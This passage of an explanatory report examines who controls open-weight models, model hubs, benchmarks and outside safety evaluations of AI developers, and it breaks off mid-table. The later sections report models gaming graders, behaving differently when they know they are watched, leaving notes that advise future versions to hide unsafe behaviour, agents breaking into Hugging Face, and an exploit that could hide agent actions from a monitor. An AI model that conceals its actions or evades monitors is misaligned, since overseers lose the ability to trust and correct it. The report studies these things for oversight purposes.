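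The developer also sets the licence terms. Meta's licence for its Llama models required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which kept its largest rivals from using the models freely. More permissive licences, such as the Apache licence on Covenant-72B, contain no such condition and are irrevocable for anyone who complies with their terms. But the developer can still release the next version under different terms.

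Open developers depend on suppliers too. Reflection AI, an American start-up that describes itself as open-source, rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month under a contract that runs from July 2026 through 2029. OODA Loop reports that after the first three months either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. SpaceX develops Grok, so a competitor can withdraw the machines Reflection needs for its next model, though not any model Reflection has already published.

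Users also need computing power. Gomes cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Lower prices help people who run their own copies, but he points out that many will buy access from a foreign cloud company instead. These users depend on that company's terms even though the weights are free.

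How much a customer loses when a closed developer cuts it off depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. One measure of this lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given score and the first open model matching it. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The leading Chinese models are nearly all open and the leading American ones nearly all closed, so this estimate roughly measures the same gap. It is probably longer because it excludes open models from American companies such as Meta.

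Both averages describe the years before 2026, and a change in any leading developer's release policy could quickly alter the lag. If either is roughly right, a customer that loses access to a closed model can switch to an open one about as good as the best model available three to seven months earlier. This limits a closed developer's power, though benchmark scores may overstate the quality of open models if their developers have trained them to do well on the tests.

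### A model that its contributors governed

BLOOM, a language model from 2022, is the best-known attempt to share decisions about a model as well as its weights. More than a thousand researchers built it in BigScience, a year-long project that Hugging Face coordinated. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. It has 176 billion weights and was trained on about 366 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training took about $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, slightly less than for Covenant-72B.

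Working groups made choices about BLOOM that a company's managers would normally make. People who knew a language helped choose the data sources for it, and the model covers 46 human languages, many of which commercial developers had neglected. Other groups wrote an ethical charter and a licence that lets anyone download the model but forbids specified harmful uses. A few engineers ran the training, as in any project of this kind.

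Garrido-Merchán counts BigScience among the collective institutions that could govern AI, alongside companies and states, and judges such institutions by Ostrom's principles. While building BLOOM, BigScience met the principle that people should be able to change the rules they work under. It did badly on monitoring and graduated penalties, because after release nobody could see who was breaking the licence or do much about it. A company's open release has the same weakness, and people outside the company also have no say in making the model.

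BigScience also had only one large source of compute. The French bodies that run the Jean Zay supercomputer could have refused the grant, which would have left the working groups with no model to govern. The project ended on schedule, and the researchers did not own a machine on which to train a successor. DeepSeek and other companies that publish weights can decide alone to train another model, and their users benefit from that continuity even though they have no vote. Collective control over one model seems achievable with a single grant, but control over a series of models would need a steady supply of chips that the members control, or several public bodies willing to lend them.

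### The hub as a layer of its own

BLOOM's files are on Hugging Face, as are those of most open models. A hub stores the weights, identifies each version, records the licence and can restrict downloads to applicants the developer has approved. Garrido-Merchán draws on an observation by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess that helps to explain why hubs gain power. Copying knowledge does not use it up, but hosting and documenting it takes money and labour, so these services can be in short supply even when the knowledge itself is free.

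Nvidia says more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Nvidia describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. That is less than 0.02% of the models on the site, but one company runs the site and can remove a model, choose which ones appear first in a search, and see which companies download what.

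In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year. Nvidia is therefore presumably paying more for the hub's position than for its present income. The deal had not closed by early December, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that it should close in the first half of 2027.

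Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised in the announcement that Hugging Face would remain open to the whole industry and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips to build on it. He said it would continue to support open models "from every model builder" and hardware from several makers, according to w.media's *NVIDIA set to acquire AI town square Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia could still make its chips the default without breaking that promise. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) asks whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products, which it could do through search rankings, ready-made settings or faster support.

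Justin Boitano, a vice-president at Nvidia, answers that Nvidia has every reason to stay neutral, because Hugging Face grows only if developers trust it. This is a fair argument as long as developers can leave. They can easily move their files to another hub, such as ModelScope, which is run by the Chinese company Alibaba. It is much harder to move the users who look for models on Hugging Face and the software that fetches files from it automatically, so a developer that leaves may lose users.

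The promise also depends on who runs Nvidia. Huang, who made it, resigned in November, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly pledged to continue with open-source AI whatever happened at Nvidia. By 3 December Huang was back as chief executive and testifying before a Senate committee. Delangue would have much less freedom to keep his pledge after the sale, since the owner could replace him.

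A competition authority could turn the promise into a legal duty or stop the purchase. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia a basic distribution point for AI. The inquiry is part of a broader examination of Nvidia that may lead to no action. Officials have also looked at Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Some AI specialists worried about losing access to the software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open. In 2022, Nvidia gave up trying to buy Arm, a British company that licenses chip designs to many of Nvidia's rivals, because of regulators' objections.

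Legal conditions can create their own problems. In 2020, China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, subject to seven conditions, two of them confidential. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China* reports that Chinese authorities made a preliminary finding in 2025 that Nvidia had broken the conditions. Nvidia said the finding concerned its compliance with American export controls. If several governments attach conditions to the Hugging Face deal, Nvidia may again be accused of breaking one government's conditions by following another's rules, this time over a site that developers in all of those countries use.

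## Benchmarks: who decides what counts as progress

People looking for a model on a hub such as Hugging Face often choose by benchmark scores. The maker of a benchmark writes or collects the questions, decides which answers count as correct and may run a *leaderboard*, a public ranking of the results. Benchmark makers can't block a release, but they can have considerable influence. Developers put scores in their launch announcements, investors and journalists treat them as a measure of quality, and OpenAI also uses test results when deciding how dangerous a new model is.

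### Counting the test makers

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) compares the organisations that make models with those that make benchmarks. It uses 418 models from a Stanford University catalogue, released between January 2018 and February 2025. The benchmarks came from a registry from the company Evidently AI, which listed 248 in June 2025. Of these, 134 met the study's conditions of a public paper, code and data under an open licence.

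The numbers of model developers and benchmark authors have both grown quickly. Before 2021, no more than two organisations a year released their first model, but 95 did so in 2023. By early 2025, more than 1,800 people had co-written a benchmark.

Cebrian and colleagues measured a test's influence by how often researchers cite it and how many programmers have starred it on GitHub, which is a way of bookmarking a project. If test $b$ has $c_b$ citations and $s_b$ stars, its weight is

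$$a_b = \log(1 + c_b) + 0.25\,\log(1 + s_b).$$

They split each test's weight equally among the $n_b$ institutions whose staff wrote it, and then added up what each institution $i$ received from all its tests:

$$A_i = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}_i} \frac{a_b}{n_b}.$$

Cebrian and colleagues call this total the institution's *authority*. The leading institution of the 424 holds about 31% of all authority, the next two hold 9.4% and 8.3%, and the top ten together hold more than 60%. The Gini coefficient is 0.89. By comparison, the most prolific producer of models made about 17% of them. They conclude that influence over tests is more concentrated than the making of models. Three countries (the United States, China and the United Kingdom) produced 83% of the benchmarks.

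The logarithms make "authority" a misleading name. A famous test with 1,000 citations and 5,000 stars weighs about 9.0, and an obscure one with 10 citations and 50 stars weighs about 3.4, so a hundred times the attention brings less than three times the weight. If three institutions wrote the famous test together, each receives 3.0, less than the 3.4 that a single institution receives for writing the obscure one alone. An institution's authority therefore depends heavily on how many tests it has written or co-written. Cebrian and colleagues checked that changing the weight on stars leaves the ranking the same, but they kept the logarithm in every version they tested.

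### Checking the figures

The reported shares do not fit the reported concentration. An institution with 31% of authority adds $0.31^2 = 0.096$ to the HHI by itself, and the top three together add 0.112. Cebrian and colleagues give an HHI of 0.042, which is possible only if no institution holds more than $\sqrt{0.042}$, or about 20%. Their adjustment for the age of the tests starts from a baseline HHI of 0.020, which allows no share above 14%, and a baseline Gini of 0.675 instead of 0.89. They also give 0.889 as the Gini for benchmarks by country, so they may have used one figure for both.

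Cebrian and colleagues attribute about 52% of models to the "next seven" producers after the largest. But 203 of the 418 models came from organisations smaller than these eight, so 52% must be the share of all eight. That leaves 35% for the seven, so the concentration index (HHI) for model producers must be between roughly 0.05 and 0.09, depending on how evenly the seven divide their share.

| | Largest share | HHI |
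|---|---|---|
| Models, by producer | 17% | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| Benchmark authority, worked out from the reported shares | 31% | at least 0.11 |
| Benchmark authority, as reported | 31% | 0.042 |
| Benchmark authority, baseline for the age adjustment | not given | 0.020 |

Cebrian and colleagues' main finding is that benchmark authority is more concentrated than model production. The shares support this, but if either reported HHI is right, benchmark authority is less concentrated and the finding is wrong.

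The comparison between countries is weak too. By their own count, 303 models came from the United States, China and the United Kingdom, 45 from other countries and 79 from places they could not identify. Excluding the unidentified ones, these three countries made 87% of the models, slightly more than the 83% of benchmarks they made.

The 31% may also be wrong because a language model supplied the affiliations. Cebrian and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each author's name, the paper's title and the year, and asked where that person worked. When the model lacks this information, it may well name a famous employer. The researchers also didn't merge different names for the same institution, which would bias the figure in the opposite direction by splitting one large organisation into several. Google has the most links of any institution in their network of tests, authors and institutions,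 and its charitable arm paid for part of the research. They state that the funders had no role in it, and describe their measures as indicative rather than definitive.

The estimates suggest that concentration is falling by about 14% a year for benchmarks and 28% a year for models, but both confidence intervals include no change, so there is no clear trend. The data are consistent with many more people taking part in benchmarking while a few institutions keep their lead. They do not show control moving to benchmarks as model-making spreads.

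### A simulation of popularity

Cebrian and colleagues also built a simulation to find out what makes one test dominate. At each step a new evaluator arrives. With probability $\gamma$ she publishes a new test, and otherwise she picks test $i$ from the existing ones with probability

$$P_i = \frac{A_i^{1.5}\, e^{-\beta O_i}}{\sum_j A_j^{1.5}\, e^{-\beta O_j}}.$$

Here $A_i$ is the number of times evaluators have already used the test, plus its starting value. Because the exponent is above 1, a test with twice the use of another attracts about 2.8 times as many newcomers. $O_i$ is the test's "over-fit debt", which represents developers learning to score well on a familiar test. It rises with each use and fades when evaluators choose something else. $\beta$ sets how much this debt deters evaluators. At the harshest setting, 0.05, twenty uses in a row cut a test's attraction by about 63%.

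Over 10,000 steps, the entry of new tests affected concentration far more than the penalty for over-use. With almost no entry, evaluators all ended up using one test, whatever the penalty. Once the entry rate $\gamma$ passed about 0.0001, the HHI stayed below 0.2 at nearly every value of the penalty $\beta$. This makes sense because a penalty only moves evaluators between existing tests, and if there is only one, they have to use it however stale it gets.

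The tipping point is much harder to believe. An entry rate of 0.0001 over 10,000 steps produces one new test on average, and about 37% of runs would have none. One newcomer can at best split the field evenly with a dominant test, which gives an HHI of 0.5. If runs start with a single test and gain $\lambda$ newcomers on average, their average HHI can't be lower than $(1 - e^{-\lambda})/\lambda$. That limit is 0.63 for an average of one newcomer and falls to 0.2 only at about five, or an entry rate of 0.0005. Cebrian and colleagues do not state how many tests the simulation started with. If it started with several, a single newcomer is unlikely to have broken the concentration.

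The simulation also measures concentration among tests, whereas the 31% is an institution's share. A university or company that publishes ten new tests adds to the range of tests while increasing its own authority. New tests would spread influence only if new organisations made them and people used them.

### What a shared test is good for

Concentration has advantages, and Cebrian and colleagues give them as much weight as the drawbacks. If every developer reports results on the same few tests, buyers can compare models directly and researchers can repeat one another's measurements. Common tests become more valuable as more organisations release models.

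Developers train for whatever the popular test measures, so abilities it leaves out get less attention. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had this effect on computer vision research. The institution that maintains a test chooses which tasks to add and what counts as failure, and its choices may favour familiar kinds of model even if nobody intends it. Of the 134 tests that met the conditions for inclusion, 13 measured bias or fairness and four measured toxic language.

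Popularity among researchers is a poor guide to which tests evaluators choose. Of the twenty tests that Cebrian and colleagues found most influential, only three are in the core of HELM, a suite that Stanford researchers assembled to cover many abilities, and none are in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. A study of citations can therefore miss much of the power in this layer, which lies in how particular organisations run particular tests.

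### Private entries in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The operators turn the votes into scores like those of chess players. If models A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that a visitor prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

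Small differences in preference decide the ranking. In the week of 9 to 15 November, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was twentieth with 1487. By the formula, visitors would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Kimi K3 about 56% of the time. Yet Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

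In April 2025 researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions accused the operators of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, of favouring a handful of companies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that these companies could test several versions of a model privately, publish the best result and withdraw the others. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

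Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are all equally good, because votes are noisy. The highest of 27 independent measurements of the same quantity will on average be about two standard errors too high. Gemini 4 Carbon's score had a margin of 10 points either way after 4,273 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5. At that level of noise, a company that published the best of 27 identical versions would gain about 10 points from luck, the same as the gap between fourth and tenth place in the November ranking. This advantage disappears if the operators discard the private votes and collect fresh ones on the released model. Fresh votes can't help if the company tests one version and releases another, as critics accused Meta of doing with Llama 4.

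Private testing also gives developers data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, an average of about 0.36% each. From each battle, a developer learns what visitors ask and which answers they like, and can train on this. In the paper's experiments, limited extra Arena data improved performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard. That test uses the same kind of requests as the Arena, so the gain reflects skill at pleasing Arena visitors and may not carry over to other work.

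The operators accepted some of the criticism and rejected some. Arena's *Our response* called it an opportunity for collaboration and listed factual errors. The critics had put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, but had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The operators' own figure was 40.9%. They also disputed the claim that private testing could add more than 100 points. The calculation above supports them as far as luck alone is concerned, since even 27 identical versions would gain only a tenth as much. But if the 40.9% is a share of models, it doesn't answer the complaint about data, because a leaderboard can list many open models and give each of them few votes.

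The critics also had an interest, because Cohere sells models that compete on the Arena. But they described the operators' power quite accurately. The operators decide how many private versions a company may enter, how often each model appears and who gets the data. A small developer can decline to take part, but it would then be missing from a ranking its customers read.

### A maths test that OpenAI owns

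Epoch AI, whose estimates of chip ownership are among the most widely used, also makes FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that it commissions from mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on it for its new model, o3. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. A LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this, and the press reported on it in January 2025.

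Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of OpenAI's sponsorship. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the solutions to all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

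OpenAI could not block a rival's score but, unlike the rival, it could study the problems in advance. Only a verbal agreement stopped it from training on them. OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide the development of o3, and nobody has produced evidence that it did. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's reported score but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested o3 on the 50 held-back problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

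Holding back 50 problems is a reasonable safeguard but a coarse one. Suppose a model can honestly solve 15% of the problems, and its developer has used the known solutions to raise its score on the other 250 to 25%. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{250} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{50}} \approx 0.057,$$

so a gap of ten percentage points is less than two standard errors and could easily be chance. Fifty problems would expose a developer that had memorised most of the answers, but probably not one that had gained a modest advantage.

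Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that it should have made openness with contributors "a non-negotiable part" of its contract with OpenAI, as *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports. Epoch AI went further in its own account, conceding that the contract never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI's promises improve disclosure but do not change who owns the benchmark. OpenAI has since commissioned harder problems for the benchmark.

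### Retiring a coding test

OpenAI has also influenced benchmarks that it doesn't own. In SWE-bench, from 2023, a model has to repair code in response to a bug report from an open-source project, and it passes if the repair satisfies hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI paid engineers to review 1,699 of the problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this version became standard in launch announcements for new models.

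On 23 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that was not in the bug report, so correct repairs that used a different name failed.

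The flawed problems number about 82, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would therefore score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left almost no room for legitimate improvement. A model could pass some flawed problems if it had seen the answers in training, and the audit found signs of this. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce details of some original repairs from memory.

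OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate panel of engineers flagged 34.1%. If about 30% are broken, a model could score at most 70% without passing any of them, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because some hidden tests were too lax to catch an incomplete fix.

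Both audits seem careful, and outsiders can check many of the examples because the tasks are public. But OpenAI was judging tests on which its own models compete. For SWE-bench Verified it examined only problems that its model tended to fail, a method that finds tests that are too strict and misses those that are too easy. An auditor with no model of its own might have started with a random sample of problems.

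Anyone can still download and run both tests, even though OpenAI has withdrawn its support. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, built its own set-up for SWE-bench Pro and publishes the results on a dashboard, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes. OpenAI's withdrawal changed which score a developer would feel obliged to report.

Companies that combine several tests into one index have similar power. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the private company Artificial Analysis, lists nine tests that count towards the company's Intelligence Index and fourteen that it has retired. Replacing a test can change the ranking of the models even if the models themselves stay the same.

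### The software around the model

A score also depends on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember from one step to the next. In 2026 OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation disagreed over the harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out by trial and error. The score for each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the model needed, squared, with a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a human took 10 scores 1%.

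ARC Prize at first gave every model the same minimal harness and kept custom software off its official leaderboard, with good reason. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game using a harness people had built for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had supplied the understanding that the test was meant to measure in the model.

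In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness threw away a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record of the game grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. With both settings switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

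François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out any harness built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every paying customer. He admitted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this was acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

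When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it with both the standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" that uses the developer's memory features. The Astra results in the table come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize.

| Model and test set | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
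| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, high reasoning | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, no reasoning | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored higher using the developer's features with no reasoning than it did using maximum reasoning without those features. One harness compares models under identical conditions, and the other measures what a customer gets from the product. ARC Prize now publishes both results, but it can't see the reasoning that the developer's features preserve, so it knows less about how Astra got the higher score. ARC Prize declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

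Publishing two scores leaves other people to choose which to cite. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower figure came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement. The pattern continued in December, when a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but only with a provider adapter (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

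The Next Web reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI responded that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version and set-up. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which sells training data, considered late changes routine and suggested that companies state what they changed whenever they revise a published score. A benchmark maker could require this for scores on its own leaderboard, but not for scores in a developer's announcement.

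## What outside evaluators may see and publish

ARC Prize could score GPT-6 Astra but could not read the reasoning that OpenAI's software carried from one move to the next. Evaluators who look for dangerous behaviour face the same problem on a larger scale. The developer owns the model, its training records and the computers that hold both, so it decides how much an outsider sees. It often also has a *redaction right*, a contractual right to remove information from the evaluator's public report.

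In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up a little control by bringing in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Their terms were quite different.

### From the public product to the office

Anyone with an account can test a released model and see how it behaves with its safeguards on, which is how most people use it. But if the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester can't tell from the refusal whether it is unable to help or has only been trained to refuse.

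Developers therefore give some evaluators a different version. To test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" copy that presumably lacked the usual restrictions, and the raw chain of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers). An evaluator with this access can measure abilities that safeguards hide, and may catch the model reasoning about whether it is being tested. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of the test before it was published.

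Some evaluators also see unreleased models and internal documents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company supplied its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, the company approved which non-public facts METR could publish, and METR then wrote the public version. In a similar review of one of Anthropic's own risk reports the year before, METR (2025) read internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. An evaluator with this access can compare a company's public claims with its private evidence, but it has to know what to ask for.

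Embedding evaluators in a company reduces that problem. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another American safety non-profit, each had one researcher inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors its AI agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. An evaluator who could only question the model would have had little chance of finding it.

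| Access | Example | What the evaluator can detect | Who controls the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Anyone with an account | Bad behaviour in the released product | The evaluator |
| Special versions through an interface | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Abilities behind the safeguards; suspicious reasoning | OpenAI, which approved the whole post |
| Internal models and documents | METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Gaps between public claims and private evidence | Each company, over its own non-public facts |
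| Embedded, for agreed questions | Apollo Research at OpenAI | When a behaviour arose in training; behaviour in internal use | Apollo over its conclusions; OpenAI over confidential evidence |
| Embedded, employee-like | METR at Anthropic | Problems that nobody thought to ask about | METR over its conclusions; Anthropic over set categories of evidence |

Greater access has not always meant greater freedom to publish. After the July pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not reveal what OpenAI had removed, although they had been able to in some earlier work. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

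### What a finished model hides

Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in *scheming* (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions), argues that outsiders can't test a model meaningfully unless they are embedded in the company developing it, because much of the risk arises before release. By the time the final version is tested, training may have rewarded the model for subverting its overseers, and the model may have tried to do so while the company's own staff were using it.

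Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint studies with OpenAI, which found that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight. The studies also found that models could increasingly favour satisfying the grader over doing what the user had asked as reinforcement learning went on. An evaluator who sees only the final version of a model can measure that preference if it shows in the model's behaviour, but can't tell which stage of training produced it.

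OpenAI itself found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Evaluators with the training records can read those notes, but those with only the finished model would have to provoke it into writing new ones.

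Rare behaviour is another reason to want internal records. If a model misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of tasks, the chance that $n$ tests catch it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests have less than a 10% chance of catching it. If all the tests are clean, the evaluator can only say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The records of 100,000 tasks done for the company's staff would contain about ten examples. They would also be better evidence, because the tasks were real work and gave the model fewer signs of a test.

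Finding those ten examples is harder than it may seem from Apollo's argument. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit went to OpenAI to investigate, at first for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 person-days of work. METR had published a note on 28 July about the questions such an inquiry should answer and the access it might need.

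The researchers published their findings on 26 August. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was overconfident or wrong. More access may therefore bring little benefit unless evaluators also have more time and people to review the material.

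### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic described this as the top level of a three-level scheme.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
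| Second | More internal information | No approval; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge this publicly |
| Third (METR) | Employee-like | Much the same as the second tier |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has begun discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

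Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company uses outside evaluators. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see that information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This works only if people trust the evaluators, so Anthropic wants them to be independent, holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

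METR can't see customer data, communications covered by legal privilege, or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic fears that details of the architecture could leak, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports, however, that the company generally tries to share even architecture when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. The METR team works apart from its colleagues, and METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't access the team's work.

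METR can publish its assessment of risks, incidents and company practice, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

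In March 2026, METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. In its review, METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Readers of such a review still can't see the redacted passages, but they can read an assessment by someone who has seen them.

Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or end their contract. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, so Anthropic still controls METR's access, even though it has given up control of METR's verdict.

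### OpenAI's four contracts

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced what it called the first phase of embedded assessments, with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems |
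| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; later, its monitors | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's internal models, through Goodfire's own analysis software |

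Unlike the others, Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. It will help them monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, and will publish some of what it learns. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He is probably right, though OpenAI may learn more from this work than from a critical report.

METR will set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI has chosen and the access the two agree on. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this arrangement is less extensive than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October. METR had argued that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same use of the company's code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

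The fullest published terms are those of Apollo and Transluce, an American non-profit research lab. The table sets them beside METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
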